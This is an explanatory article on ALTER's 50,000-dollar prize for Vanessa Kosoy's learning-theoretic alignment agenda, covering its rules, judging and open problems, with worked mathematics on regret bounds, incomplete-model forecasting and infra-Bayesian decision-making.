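# The ALTER prize for progress on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda

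## The research agenda and the prize in brief

The ALTER prize was a contest for mathematical research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In September 2022 ALTER, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, offered 50,000 US dollars for the best substantial contribution to Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic research agenda. Entrants had until the end of September 2023. ALTER received one submission, which did not win the prize. Kosoy wrote the announcement, *Prize and fast track to alignment research at ALTER*, and said her main reason for the contest was to recruit researchers. ALTER would consider the winner for a research post.

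ALTER is an Israeli charity with interests beyond mathematics. David Manheim heads its research and policy work. In *ALTER Israel*, Manheim (2022) reported that ALTER, which he had begun founding the year before, now had funding and would build up academic and policy work in Israel on catastrophic and existential risks. In its end-of-year update, ALTER (2023) described a policy fellow's work on iodization and biosecurity, and listed Kosoy as a board member. Lightspeed Grants gave ALTER $316,900 specifically for learning-theoretic AI research, according to the EA Forum's page *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*.

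Kosoy has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and worked in software for many years, mostly on computer vision. She told Will Petillo in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy on the Value of Theoretical Research for AI* (December 2023) that she began alignment research in her free time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to study existential risk from AI, later paid her for it, and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund then let her work on it full time.

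### Why a theory of agents

Kosoy first set out the agenda in 2018. She restated it in April 2023 in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, partly as a resource for people considering competing for the prize. The goal is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. She uses "agent" to mean a system, such as a human or an alien, that has goals, learns a sophisticated model of the world and uses that model to make long-term plans.

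Kosoy wants to prevent catastrophes caused by AI agents that plan towards goals their makers did not intend. Her proposed defence is also an agent, capable enough to protect people from the others. Calling such an agent aligned is a claim about how it will behave in situations nobody has tested. She thinks experiments alone cannot support that claim, because without an underlying theory nobody can be confident that the results carry over to new domains, larger scales or different algorithms.

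With a theory, a researcher could build a mathematical model and prove within it that a given design is aligned, or at least state a precise, well-supported conjecture. The remaining doubt would concern the model's assumptions. Kosoy compares this with cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure does not protect someone who uses their birthday as a password, but engineers who have the proof know which assumptions to check. She also expects a theory to help even without a proof, just as concepts such as heat and work help engine designers reason better even when they calculate nothing.

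The tools come mainly from statistical learning theory, which covers how much data a learner needs, and computational complexity theory, which covers how much computation a problem requires. Kosoy uses them because she hypothesizes that most of what people mean by thinking is learning about an unknown environment. She considers this hypothesis well supported by the recent success of machine learning.

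Kosoy also argues that every basic question about agency is relevant. If an AI lacks some feature of agency that nobody understands, it is probably too weak to protect anyone. If it has the feature, nobody can explain why, and it is probably misaligned, since alignment is a small target. People have often built working devices before they understood them, so the second claim needs defending. In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy defends it by arguing that blind trial and error will eventually produce capable agents, as evolution did, because capability helps in almost any open-ended environment. Trial and error has no similar tendency to produce human values, which are complicated and depend on accidents of evolution.

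### Learning and regret, with two slot machines

Reinforcement learning is the part of learning theory closest to Kosoy's idea of an agent. An agent repeatedly takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward, aiming to collect as much reward as possible over time. The *environment* is whatever determines which observations and rewards follow which actions. A *policy* is a complete rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far. The agent does not know its environment at the start, but it has a set of hypotheses about the environment and a *prior*, which assigns each hypothesis a probability before any evidence comes in.

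Suppose a gambler faces two slot machines, the textbook "two-armed bandit" problem. One machine pays a dollar on 60 per cent of plays and the other on 40 per cent, but the gambler does not know which is which. A natural prior gives each of the two hypotheses a probability of one half. Someone who knew which machine was better would always play it and earn 60 cents a round on average. *Regret* is the gap between those earnings and what the gambler's own policy earns.

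A gambler who tosses a coin each round earns 50 cents on average, so regret grows by 10 cents a round for as long as play continues. A better policy is to play each machine *m* times and then stay with whichever paid more. Each trial of the worse machine costs 20 cents, so the test phase costs 0.2*m* dollars. There is also a risk that luck makes the worse machine look better. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, puts the chance of that at no more than e^(−0.02*m*). Over *T* rounds the expected regret is therefore at most

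0.2*m* + 0.2*T* · e^(−0.02*m*).

If the gambler sets *m* to 50 ln *T*, where ln is the natural logarithm, the second term shrinks to 20 cents and the bound becomes 10 ln *T* + 0.2 dollars.

| Rounds played | Regret when tossing a coin | Bound on regret when testing first | That bound per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 | $69 | 6.9 cents |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | $92 | 0.92 cents |
| 100,000 | $10,000 | $115 | 0.12 cents |
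| 1,000,000 | $100,000 | $138 | 0.014 cents |

Playing ten times as long adds only about 23 dollars of regret, so the regret per round falls towards zero. In this sense the second gambler learns, unlike the first. This gambler knows the two payout rates in advance, though not which machine has which, but algorithms that start without knowing the rates can also keep regret growing more slowly than time. A regret bound is a theorem that limits regret in this way.

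The bound in the table holds whichever machine is better, which matters to Kosoy. A "Bayes-optimal" agent instead follows the policy that earns the most on average across all its hypotheses, weighted by the prior, and it may still do badly in the environment it actually inhabits. If it starts out nearly certain that an untried machine never pays, it may never try that machine and so never find out otherwise. As Kosoy points out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, people live in one universe, and a good average over imagined universes does not by itself explain why an agent would succeed in this one. Regret bounds also bear directly on alignment, because if an AI is supposed to learn a person's values, somebody has to show that it can do so from the available data in a practical length of time.

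All of this rests on *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses. Suppose the left machine starts out better, but after 1,000 rounds the casino quietly cuts its payout rate from 60 per cent to 10, while the right machine's stays at 40. Neither of the gambler's hypotheses allows for this. A gambler who plans to play 10,000 rounds finishes testing after 922 of them, almost certainly settles on the left machine, and then loses 30 cents a round for the last 9,000 rounds. That comes to 2,700 dollars, instead of the 92 the theorem guaranteed. The theorem is still true, but its assumption has failed. Kosoy expects it to fail for any realistic agent, because the world is more complicated than anything inside it can simulate, and it contains other agents who are trying to predict one another.

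### From AIXI to a list of open problems

Kosoy's starting point is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI's hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be generating what it observes. Its prior gives shorter programs more probability, which is a formal version of Occam's razor, and it follows the policy with the highest expected reward under that prior. No computer can run AIXI, since some of those programs never finish and no general method can identify which. It would not be safe either, because someone would still have to give it the right goal. Kosoy sorts its shortcomings into five problems, and they organise the foundational part of the agenda:

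1. Real agents have limited computing power. Kosoy wants a prior that is rich enough to describe the real world and still allows efficient planning and learning.
2. AIXI satisfies no regret bound. In some environments a single wrong action does permanent damage. In others the reward depends on a password that an agent can find only by brute force, and each extra binary digit doubles the number of passwords to try. Realizability is a third difficulty.
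3. AIXI's goals concern only its own observations, whereas people care about things they never see, such as how many other people have malaria.
4. AIXI looks for simple descriptions of its own stream of observations. Physicists look for simple laws of particles and fields, and the same laws would be horrendously complicated as equations for the colours on somebody's retina.
5. AIXI is a model of an ideal agent. Alignment also requires a way to recognise actual, imperfect agents and to work out what they want.

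Under these headings Kosoy lists eighteen numbered research directions. One of them is infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses describe the world only in part. She also informally sketches a design for an aligned AI, Physicalist Superimitation, which would identify its user, infer the user's values and pursue them more capably than the user could. Her case for the agenda does not depend on this sketch. She plans to find fairly good solutions to the five problems first, then study simplified models of the design under increasingly realistic assumptions, and build something only at the end.

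Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that adding people to a programme does little to speed it up. Kosoy replied that her agenda had many well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel, and she planned to put considerable effort into finding those people. The prize was part of that effort. In a later review of her own article, she still described the shortage of competent researchers as the bottleneck.

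### The distance from present systems

The main doubt about the agenda is that its theorems, even if correct, may not apply to the AI systems companies are building. Those systems come from deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, and nobody has a full mathematical account of why it works. The agenda's theorems concern idealised learners with explicit hypotheses and priors.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this gap as a research problem. *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, asks for guarantees about agents that can run on frontier-scale hardware, so that proofs apply to real systems "rather than to theoretical proxies such as Solomonoff inductors", which are predictors built on AIXI's prior. It cites Kosoy there, and its two candidate starting points for a computable replacement, string machines and compositional polytope-MDPs, also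 come from her work. Both are formal languages for describing complicated environments in terms of simpler parts. AISI's request is therefore close to the first of Kosoy's five problems.

Solving that problem would yield an agent that a computer could run, but companies do not build their networks on the kind of prior Kosoy is looking for. She thinks it plausible that deep learning algorithms already learn with something like it, though nobody has shown this. She gives the theory of deep learning a lower priority, partly because many academics already work on it and partly because a breakthrough could make AI more capable before anyone knows how to make it safe.

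Petillo asked Kosoy why researchers should not simply collect data on existing systems and revise their theories as they go. Kosoy answered that nobody can extrapolate reliably from measurements without a theory. A trend may hold until the system enters a different regime or developers switch to a different kind of algorithm, and by then it may be too late to correct the forecast. She compared this with climate science, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. Without that physics, people would have only a correlation to argue about, and she thinks that is the current state of the debate over AI.

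This is a good argument for having some theory, but a weaker one for having this theory in particular, since a theory of how neural networks train and generalise would also help people to extrapolate. Much of AISI's list is about training and generalisation. Kosoy argues for the more general approach on the grounds that today's algorithms may not be the ones that lead to human-level AI, and that a theory of value learning has to cover the humans whose values the AI is learning.

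She sees three ways the work could matter in practice. Researchers might one day understand deep learning well enough to combine that understanding with her theory of agents. They might use her theory to design new algorithms that replace deep learning. Or they might prove things about simple algorithms and build practical ones by analogy, as deep Q-learning, which uses neural networks, follows the simpler and better-understood Q-learning. The first depends on a theory of deep learning that does not exist yet, and the second on new algorithms that can compete with it. The third looks the most attainable but gives up the most, since the proofs would not cover the practical algorithms.

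All three take time, and Kosoy disagreed with some of her own supporters about how much remained. MIRI had by then turned towards public outreach and policy, because its people believed there was too little time to develop such a theory. Kosoy told Petillo in 2023 that she expected multiple decades to pass before AI posed an existential risk, and that any delay won through policy would help only if somebody used it to work on the foundations. Her reply to the doubt about relevance is much weaker if that estimate is too long. Later reviewers of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raised the possibility that AI systems will do much of the research. One of them thought this made AIXI-style safety work overrated as a way of reducing existential risk. Another thought it made the agenda underrated, because automated researchers will need well-posed problems and Kosoy has written some down.

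## The rules: what counted as progress and how it was judged

Work on the agenda was eligible only if it fell under one of eight topics. ALTER named them in the language of Kosoy's technical articles. In plainer words, an entrant could:

1. study the mathematical properties of a definition of intelligence based on the lengths of computer programs;
2. build models of how an AI could learn someone's values, starting from that definition;
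3. take up any follow-up question in the article on infra-Bayesian physicalism, which describes agents that do not treat their own viewpoint as special;
4. study infra-Bayesian logic, a language for stating partial hypotheses about the world, and its uses in reinforcement learning;
5. study learning agents in games where large populations of players meet in random groups, and find out how far infra-Bayesianism helps with the grain-of-truth problem, the difficulty of giving each agent a prior that includes the others' actual behaviour;
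6. study conjectures that connect superrationality, a kind of cooperation between agents who reason alike, with equilibria in which players usually but not always choose their best move;
7. study "infra-Bayesian Turing reinforcement learning", in which an agent can run programs on a computer of its own and learn from the results;
8. develop a theory of reinforcement learning with traps, mistakes that the agent can never undo.

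Seven of the eight topics come almost word for word from ALTER's *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*, an April 2022 job advertisement that described ten open problems. The prize added the conjectures about superrationality and left out four of the ten, including further work on rewards that the agent cannot perceive. That omission is slightly odd, because the announcement cites two theorems on this subject as examples of substantial progress. Work extending those theorems would have counted only if it also advanced one of the eight topics. The mathematician ALTER hired could propose a new direction if Kosoy thought it important enough. Entrants could not, though ALTER said it might add topics during the year.

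An entry could be a post or series of posts on LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers publish, or a paper on arXiv, a public server for research papers. Neither requires peer review. A reader asked whether work submitted to academic venues would also be considered, and Kosoy replied, "Yes, absolutely! The contest is not a publication venue." A mathematician could therefore enter an ordinary research paper and still submit it to an academic venue if it didn't win.

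Teams could enter, and a winning team would split the money equally or by its own agreement. ALTER excluded its board members, the judges, and the judges' first-degree relatives and romantic partners. It also excluded anyone it employed or supported, which ruled out the people it was already funding to work on the agenda, including the mathematician it had just hired. Intellectual ties to a judge did not disqualify anyone, so a judge's former co-author could have entered.

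### A difficult theorem or an unexpected definition

To win, an entry had to contribute substantially to the mathematical theory of its topic. It also had to contain a new and relevant theorem that is difficult to prove, or a new, relevant and unexpected mathematical definition "with an array of natural properties". This did not guarantee a prize, since the judges could agree that an entry contained a difficult theorem and still score it too low to win.

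The gambler's regret bound is a correct theorem about learning, but it would not have qualified for the prize, because textbooks on bandit problems contain similar results and the proof is short.

A competent mathematician who had never heard of the agenda could check whether a proof is correct. Novelty is harder to establish, because an entrant or a judge could miss earlier work, as the agenda's founders did. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy proposed a new setting for reinforcement learning that she called unifilar MDPs, and later added a note saying that it was already in the literature under another name. Adam Shimi (2021), in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, reports that Kosoy and her collaborator Alexander Appel finished most of their research on infra-Bayesianism before learning of earlier books on imprecise probabilities. Those books already used sets of probability distributions,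 though they did not cover the decision theory.

There is no agreed measure of difficulty, and length is an unreliable guide because a long proof may just be tedious and a short one may have taken years to find. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), an episode of a podcast on AI risk research, Kosoy said that in her own work she makes the strongest simplifying assumptions that do not make a problem trivial, then tries to prove something that takes real work and does not follow directly from how she set up the definitions. The prize announcement used the word "difficult", which sounds like a higher standard, and its only guide to how much higher was a list of four known results that would have counted as substantial when they were new.

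"Unexpected" and "natural" depend even more on the reader. "Unexpected" was probably there to exclude routine extensions, such as rewriting a standard reinforcement learning concept in infra-Bayesian terms, and it takes a specialist to recognize which extensions are routine.

Measures of intelligence provide an example of a natural property. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined a measure that depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, and no theorem limits how much the choice matters. Two people who chose different languages could rank the same agents differently. Kosoy proposed another measure, for which changing the language changes the score only by a bounded amount. This does not prove that her measure is the right one, but it removes one reason to think it arbitrary. She lists four such properties. She also compares her formula with some similar-looking ones, and slightly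 prefers it to two of them because she does not know whether they share one of the four. Each property is a mathematical statement that can be proved or disproved, but deciding that a good measure should have these properties takes taste.

Kosoy's description of her working method on the podcast AXRP suggests why the prize rewarded definitions as well as theorems. She described two linked tasks, turning an informal problem into mathematics and solving the resulting mathematics. If a model leads to conclusions that make no sense for its intended use, she changes the assumptions. Sometimes the mathematics leads to a better way of thinking about the informal problem. A prize for theorems alone would have rewarded only the second task, and the first may be harder in a field that is still looking for its basic concepts. For example, proving a regret bound for agents that model the world incompletely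 requires first defining what an incomplete model is and what regret means for an agent that has one.

An entrant who submitted a definition also had to prove an array of properties about it. The individual proofs could be easier, as long as together they showed that the definition was worth having. Two of the four example results are definitions, and the announcement lists each "with the various theorems proved about it".

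### Why ALTER did not simply post a conjecture

Under the prize's rules, a mathematician could spend several months proving something new and correct, then learn that the panel did not find it difficult enough. ALTER could instead have stated one conjecture and offered 50,000 dollars for a proof. Entrants would then have known exactly what earned the money and could have estimated their odds before committing the time, and the judges would only have had to check the proof.

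A bounty needs a conjecture worth proving, and a young theory may not have one in its final form. Kosoy published a candidate in April 2023, while the contest was open. She conjectured, roughly, that anyone who knew the complete policy of an ideal goal-maximising agent could recover its goal, apart from differences too small to matter. She later added that the conjecture was false as stated, though other versions might be true. If ALTER had offered money for a proof, nobody could have collected it, and money for a refutation might have gone to a counterexample that exposed a flaw in the wording but left the underlying question open.

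The prize's criteria were better suited to this situation. Someone who found the flaw, worked out a better notion of when two goals are equivalent, and proved the corrected statement would have had a plausible entry under the second topic. The criteria also let entrants use tools that Kosoy had not thought of. She said her purpose was to find researchers, and choosing what to prove is a large part of research. A bounty would have tested only whether someone could prove a statement she had chosen.

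ALTER could have combined the two by offering small bounties on several precise questions and keeping the main prize for work that opened up something new. Only the sixth topic was about existing conjectures, and it carried no separate reward.

### Twelve points out of sixteen

Kosoy would first choose three finalists. A panel of four judges, Shimi, Appel, Daniel Filan and Kosoy, would then each give every finalist between 0 and 4 points. ALTER would award the prize only if an entry scored at least 12 of the 16 available points. If several did, the entry with the highest total would win, and entries tied for first place would split the money.

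| Scores from the four judges | Total | Enough to win? |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | Yes |
| 4, 4, 2, 2 | 12 | Yes |
| 4, 4, 4, 0 | 12 | Yes |
| 4, 3, 3, 1 | 11 | No |
| 4, 4, 3, 0 | 11 | No |

An entry therefore needed an average of 3, and the judges could withhold at most four points between them. An entry that got a zero from one judge could still reach the threshold, but only if the other three gave full marks. An entry that got a 1 from two judges could not, because its total could not exceed 10. The announcement did not say what each score meant. If one judge used 3 for "good" and another used it for "nearly perfect", they would have applied quite different standards, and with a fixed threshold that could decide the result.

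ALTER said it would announce the winner but keep the scores private. This would spare losing authors some embarrassment, and it may help judges be frank about the work of people they might meet again. But the public could not tell an entry that scored 11 from one that scored 2. The announcement did not promise written reasons either, so entrants to similar contests later might have no explanation of the judging to learn from.

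The rules also did not specify a smaller award, although their statement that "the main prize" would not be awarded below 12 points suggests that others might exist. Other alignment contests spread their money more widely. AI Alignment Awards, which ran contests on two set problems, advertised prizes of up to $100,000 and expected most to fall between $1,000 and $20,000. LessWrong's *2017 2019 ai alignment prize* reports that the four rounds of that earlier prize rewarded 6, 5, 2 and 4 people, and that a prize for work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows, paid $274,000 to 32 winners out of 197 entries.

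AI Alignment Awards wanted to raise awareness of AI safety and required no experience in the field, so many small prizes suited it. ALTER wanted one or a few people who could already do advanced research, and a modest partial result might not have identified them. Still, a runner-up prize of a few thousand dollars would have cost ALTER little, reduced the risk for entrants, and given promising but unfinished work some public recognition.

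### Judges from inside the programme

Two of the four judges, Kosoy and Appel, had developed much of the work that entries would extend. Filan said in a 2021 episode of his podcast, AXRP, that they had developed infra-Bayesianism together, and the theory appears by name in four of the eight topics. The other two judges, Filan and Shimi, were less involved in the work but familiar with it. Filan had interviewed Kosoy at length about her work and later reviewed a draft of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Shimi had written a long guide to infra-Bayesianism.

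Shimi's guide also shows why ALTER would have struggled to find a panel of outsiders. He called the original articles "really dense" and said he would not explain every proof because he was not sure he understood them all. He had trouble with some of the abstractions even after going back and forth between twenty Wikipedia pages. Kosoy and Appel had answered all his questions, but few other readers could count on that help. He wrote this more than two years before the deadline and may well have learned more by then, but the panel probably still depended on Kosoy and Appel, who wrote the articles, for the hardest infra-Bayesian proofs.

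Outside mathematicians could have checked the proofs with enough time, but would have found it much harder to say whether a definition was unexpected or whether a theorem removed an obstacle that had held up the agenda. Kosoy and Appel knew which approaches they had already tried. The winner might also go on to work with Kosoy, so her opinion of the entry mattered in a way it would not in a contest meant only to honour good mathematics.

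Judges may favour work that builds on their own. Suppose an entrant had proved that infra-Bayesianism does not help with the grain-of-truth problem. The fifth topic was how far it helps, so a difficult theorem with a negative answer would have qualified. But it would have shown that part of two judges' own theory was less useful than they had hoped, and nobody outside the panel could have known whether that affected their scores. An entrant with a rival approach to incomplete models would have faced a similar worry. Kosoy, however, has been open about problems in her own work. In the article that proposed her conjecture, she marked it as false and called one consequence of infra-Bayesian physicalism a "bizarre constraint" on what an agent can value.

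The scoring gave some protection against favouritism, because an entry given 4 by both Kosoy and Appel still needed 4 more points from Filan and Shimi. It gave much less protection against unfair rejection. Kosoy and Appel could prevent an award by giving 3 points or fewer between them, and Kosoy alone could leave an entry out of the final. Kosoy also sat on the board of ALTER, which would keep its 50,000 dollars if nobody reached the threshold. Nothing suggests that this influenced a decision, but the scores were private, so entrants could not check.

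Larger funders can review work more thoroughly. UK AISI received over 800 applications for the first round of its Alignment Project, a grant programme. It assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the ability of the team, then sent 101 shortlisted proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. ALTER, a small charity offering a single prize, could not have copied that, but it could have asked one outside learning theorist to check the novelty and correctness of each finalist, and published a paragraph explaining the result. ALTER's panel was reasonable for choosing a colleague, but the panel's verdict would have meant less to a reader who wanted to know how good the work was by the standards of mathematics in general.

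### The job and the help on offer

Hiring was Kosoy's main reason for the prize, but the "fast track" to a research post at ALTER meant only that ALTER would consider winning authors who wanted the post. If a winning entry had several interested authors, ALTER would consider hiring at least one and quite likely all of them, depending on its money and its capacity to support them.

The announcement referred entrants to ALTER's April job advertisement for details of the post. The job was full-time, could be done from most places in the world, and paid between 60,000 and 180,000 dollars a year. Even the lowest salary was more than the prize, so the job was the larger reward for someone who wanted the work. Applicants for the advertised position needed a record of proving original theorems, but prize entrants did not, because a winning entry would itself be evidence of their ability. In principle,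 a talented person with no publications could therefore get the job through the prize.

The caveat about money was serious. In its end-of-2022 update, ALTER reported that the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose charitable fund had given it a grant, had frozen that grant and made it hard to receive money from other funders. ALTER expected to have enough to operate through the end of 2023 once the delayed grants arrived, but the contest closed only three months before the end of that year. The Lightspeed grant for learning-theoretic research may have eased the problem, but an entrant who read the update in January 2023 had reason to doubt that a post would be available.

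The fast track also applied only if ALTER awarded the prize. An author who fell one point short was not entitled to be considered, although ALTER could still contact someone whose work it liked. The rule tied hiring to a threshold designed for a different purpose. An interesting failed attempt can show that someone would make a good researcher even if it doesn't contribute substantially to the theory.

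ALTER promised no guidance or mentorship, and Kosoy regarded this as an advantage, since she wanted to identify people who needed little of either. She did expect to be available to comment on well-written research proposals, and encouraged anyone unsure whether their idea was eligible to send one. Her comments were probably the most valuable help on offer, because they let an entrant find out early whether she thought a question was worth pursuing. They also meant that she might have helped to shape an entry before she judged it.

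Entrants could ask technical questions in comments on Kosoy's and Appel's posts or on a Discord server, where one of the two often answered. Kosoy invited good-faith contestants to the server on request, and asked people who wrote to her about an invitation or a proposal to attach a CV.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* appeared seven months after the announcement and less than six months before the deadline. Until then, entrants had to use Kosoy's 2018 article and the technical posts to work out why the problems mattered. The overview renamed the subject of the prize's seventh topic "metacognitive agents", because Kosoy had decided the old name wrongly implied that there were no traps. It also recommended work on string machines and compositional polytope-MDPs, neither of which was among the prize's eight topics.

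## Forecasting with incomplete models, and inframeasures

Two of the four results that ALTER named as examples of substantial progress concern what a learner can still achieve when realizability fails because the world is too complicated for any of its hypotheses. One is Theorem 1 of Kosoy's 2017 paper on forecasting. The other is Definition 7 of Appel's August 2020 article *Basic Inframeasure Theory*, which extends the idea from forecasting to choosing actions.

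*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) starts from the idea that a very complicated environment may still have some simple features. A forecaster should be able to learn those features even if it cannot learn the rest.

Suppose every even-numbered bit in an infinite sequence is 0, while the odd-numbered bits follow no rule that the forecaster could learn. A much larger computer might produce the odd bits, or an opponent might pick them after reading the forecasts. A person watching the sequence would soon predict 0 at the even positions and give up on predicting the odd ones.

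A Bayesian forecaster may not manage this. Suppose it initially gives equal probability to two hypotheses. Under the first, every even bit is 0 and each odd bit has a 95 per cent chance of being 0. Under the second, a fair coin decides every bit. After 200 bits, the even bits have all been 0, while the odd bits have been 0 fifty times and 1 fifty times. This sequence has probability 0.95^50 × 0.05^50 under the first hypothesis and 0.5^200 under the second, which is about 900,000 times larger. Although the first hypothesis was right about every even bit, it was so wrong about the odd bits that the forecaster is now almost certain of the second. The forecaster therefore gives the next even bit only a 50 per cent chance of being 0.

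Adding a third hypothesis, in which even bits are always 0 and odd bits are coin flips, would fix this example. But no list of complete hypotheses can cover everything an opponent might do with the odd bits. As *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) notes, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved that a forecaster can even give weight to every computable source of data and still have no guarantee of learning a computable rule that covers only some of the positions.

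### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Kosoy's remedy is to allow hypotheses that leave some things unspecified. An *incomplete model* is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences of observations. In the example, it is the set of all distributions under which every even bit is certain to be 0. In one member, a fair coin decides the odd bits. In another, the odd bits are the binary digits of pi, and in others they depend on the earlier bits in ways too complicated for the forecaster to work out. "Convex" means that a weighted average of any two members is also a member, which is true here because averaging two distributions that make every even bit 0 gives another that does the same. The model assigns no probabilities to its members, a kind of uncertainty that economists call Knightian, after Frank Knight.

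An incomplete model can restrict what happens as well as when it happens. In one of Kosoy's examples, each observation is a number from 0 to 3, and under the model the next number is always odd. Another example describes a faulty sensor with three possible readings, which gives a reading at random 30 per cent of the time. Each reading therefore has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is pointing at, and the model consists of every distribution with that property.

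Theorem 1 shows that for any finite or countably infinite list of incomplete models, there is a single forecasting rule whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that contains the true distribution. The true distribution can be arbitrarily complicated, and it can even depend on the forecasts.

The forecasts need not converge to the truth. In the bit example, the forecaster's probability for a 0 at the next even position tends to 1, but the theorem does not restrict its predictions for the odd positions. Kosoy describes the setting as partially realizable, meaning that one model on the list has to be true but can leave most of the world unexplained.

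There are also technical assumptions. The observations at each step must come from a compact space, such as a finite set or the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive. For every possible history of the first *n* observations, each model also needs a set of distributions describing what it implies about the future. Kosoy calls this updated version of the model a "regular upper bound". It must be convex, include the correct conditional forecast for every member of the original model (except on histories with probability zero), and have a closed graph, which is a continuity condition.

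These conditions stop the updated set from being too small, but it could still be too big. The set of all distributions satisfies them, and every forecast trivially converges to that set. When the observations come from a finite set, as with bits, there is always a smallest set that satisfies the conditions, and the theorem is strongest when applied to it. In the example, after 200 bits, the smallest set contains the distributions that agree with those bits and make every later even-numbered bit 0.

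### How far ahead the forecasts become reliable

"Converge" also needs a definition, because there is more than one way to measure the distance between two forecasts of an infinite future. Kosoy uses the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, better known in computer science as the earth mover's distance. It is the largest difference between a function's average values under the two forecasts, among all functions of the sequence that are small enough and vary gradually enough.

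Whether a function varies gradually depends on which sequences count as close together. In Kosoy's example, two sequences are at distance 1 if they differ at the next bit, and the distance halves for each further bit on which they agree. She restarts this scale from the present at every step. Otherwise the theorem would be trivial, because any two forecasts that agree with a long enough past would count as close.

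Suppose that the forecast is at distance *d* from the even-bits model, and the next bit is an even one. The definition of the metric then gives a bound on how much probability the forecaster can still put on a violation of the rule. For an even bit *k* places beyond the next one, the forecast probability of a 1 is at most

(1 + 2^*k*) · *d*.

With *d* equal to 0.001, that is 0.2 per cent for the next bit and 1.7 per cent for the bit four places later. For the bit ten places later, the formula gives more than 100 per cent, which guarantees nothing. As *d* shrinks, the forecasts become reliable further ahead, but they need never be reliable about the whole future.

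Bayesian forecasters do better when realizability holds, meaning that one of their hypotheses describes the entire environment correctly. Their forecasts then converge in total variation, so the largest difference between the forecast and true probabilities of any event, however distant, goes to zero. Other learning methods have guarantees that hold for any sequence, but those guarantees usually cover only short-term forecasts. Kosoy's theorem falls between these two kinds of result.

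If only the next observation mattered, the even-bits example would be a case of the "sleeping experts" problem in online learning, in which each expert makes predictions only at certain times. Kosoy's theorem is more general because it also covers longer-term forecasts and allows for experts who predict only a feature of the next observation, like the one who knows that it will be odd.

### A market that nobody can beat

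Kosoy proves the theorem by treating forecasts as prices in a betting market. If the forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.8, a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens costs 80 cents, and gamblers can buy or sell tickets at that price. Each gambler is a mathematical rule that places bets based on all the observations and forecasts so far. Kosoy adapted the method from *logical inductors*, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements in a similar way.

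She begins with one gambler. If the gambler's bets change continuously with the prices, there are prices at which the gambler cannot make a profit, whatever happens next. For example, if a gambler always buys a ticket that pays one dollar when the next bit is 0, then at a price of one dollar the gambler can only break even or lose. For more complicated betting rules, a fixed-point theorem proves that suitable prices exist but doesn't give a practical way to find them.

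Kosoy next handles infinitely many gamblers at once. She limits how much each can lose and multiplies their bets by 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so that their total possible losses are finite. She then sets the prices so that the gamblers as a group never profit. One gambler's winnings must therefore come from the others' losses, so no gambler can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited one.

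Finally, Kosoy assigns gamblers to each incomplete model. Convexity matters here because the Hahn–Banach theorem separates a point from a closed convex set that does not contain it. When the point is a forecast and the set is a model, this separation gives a bet with zero expected profit under the forecast and positive expected profit under every distribution in the model.

For example, if the forecaster gives the next even bit an 80 per cent chance of being 0, the gambler for the even-bits model buys a ticket for 80 cents. If the model is true, the gambler is sure to make 20 cents. If the forecaster kept making this mistake, the gambler's winnings would grow without limit, which the prices rule out. The forecast probability must therefore tend to 1.

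With the faulty sensor, the gambler can lose individual bets through bad luck. Kosoy handles this with martingale theory, the mathematics of fair and favourable games. If every bet has an expected profit of at least some fixed fraction of the amount at risk, and the gambler keeps betting forever, total winnings grow to infinity with probability 1. Bets about the distant future tie up the gambler's budget for a long time, so the gambler makes no new bet until the earlier ones are nearly settled.

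This is a difficult theorem by the standards of the prize. The proof combines fixed points, separation of convex sets and martingales, and needs a result that lets the prices depend on the past in a way probability theory can handle. It gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy set aside the question of how much computation the forecaster would need. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* has since bounded the total expected squared error for a narrower class of models, in which the constraints are computable intervals. Its predictor relies on an idealised oracle, so it too could not be run on a computer as described.

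### Choosing by the worst case

Unlike a forecaster, an agent has to act as well as predict. If its model is incomplete, an action may have a different expected reward under each distribution in the set, so the agent cannot simply choose the action with the highest expected reward. In infra-Bayesianism, the agent evaluates each policy by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, and picks the policy with the highest such value.

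Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 0.3 and 0.7. It can buy a ticket that pays 1 on heads, a ticket that pays 1 on tails, or both, at 0.4 per ticket.

| Purchase | Expected profit if the chance of heads is 0.3 | Expected profit if it is 0.7 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads ticket | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Tails ticket | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
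| Both tickets | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The agent would refuse either ticket on its own but buy the pair. The heads ticket does worst when heads is unlikely and the tails ticket does worst when heads is likely, so no single coin is the worst case for both. Together the tickets cost 0.8 and pay exactly 1 however the coin lands.

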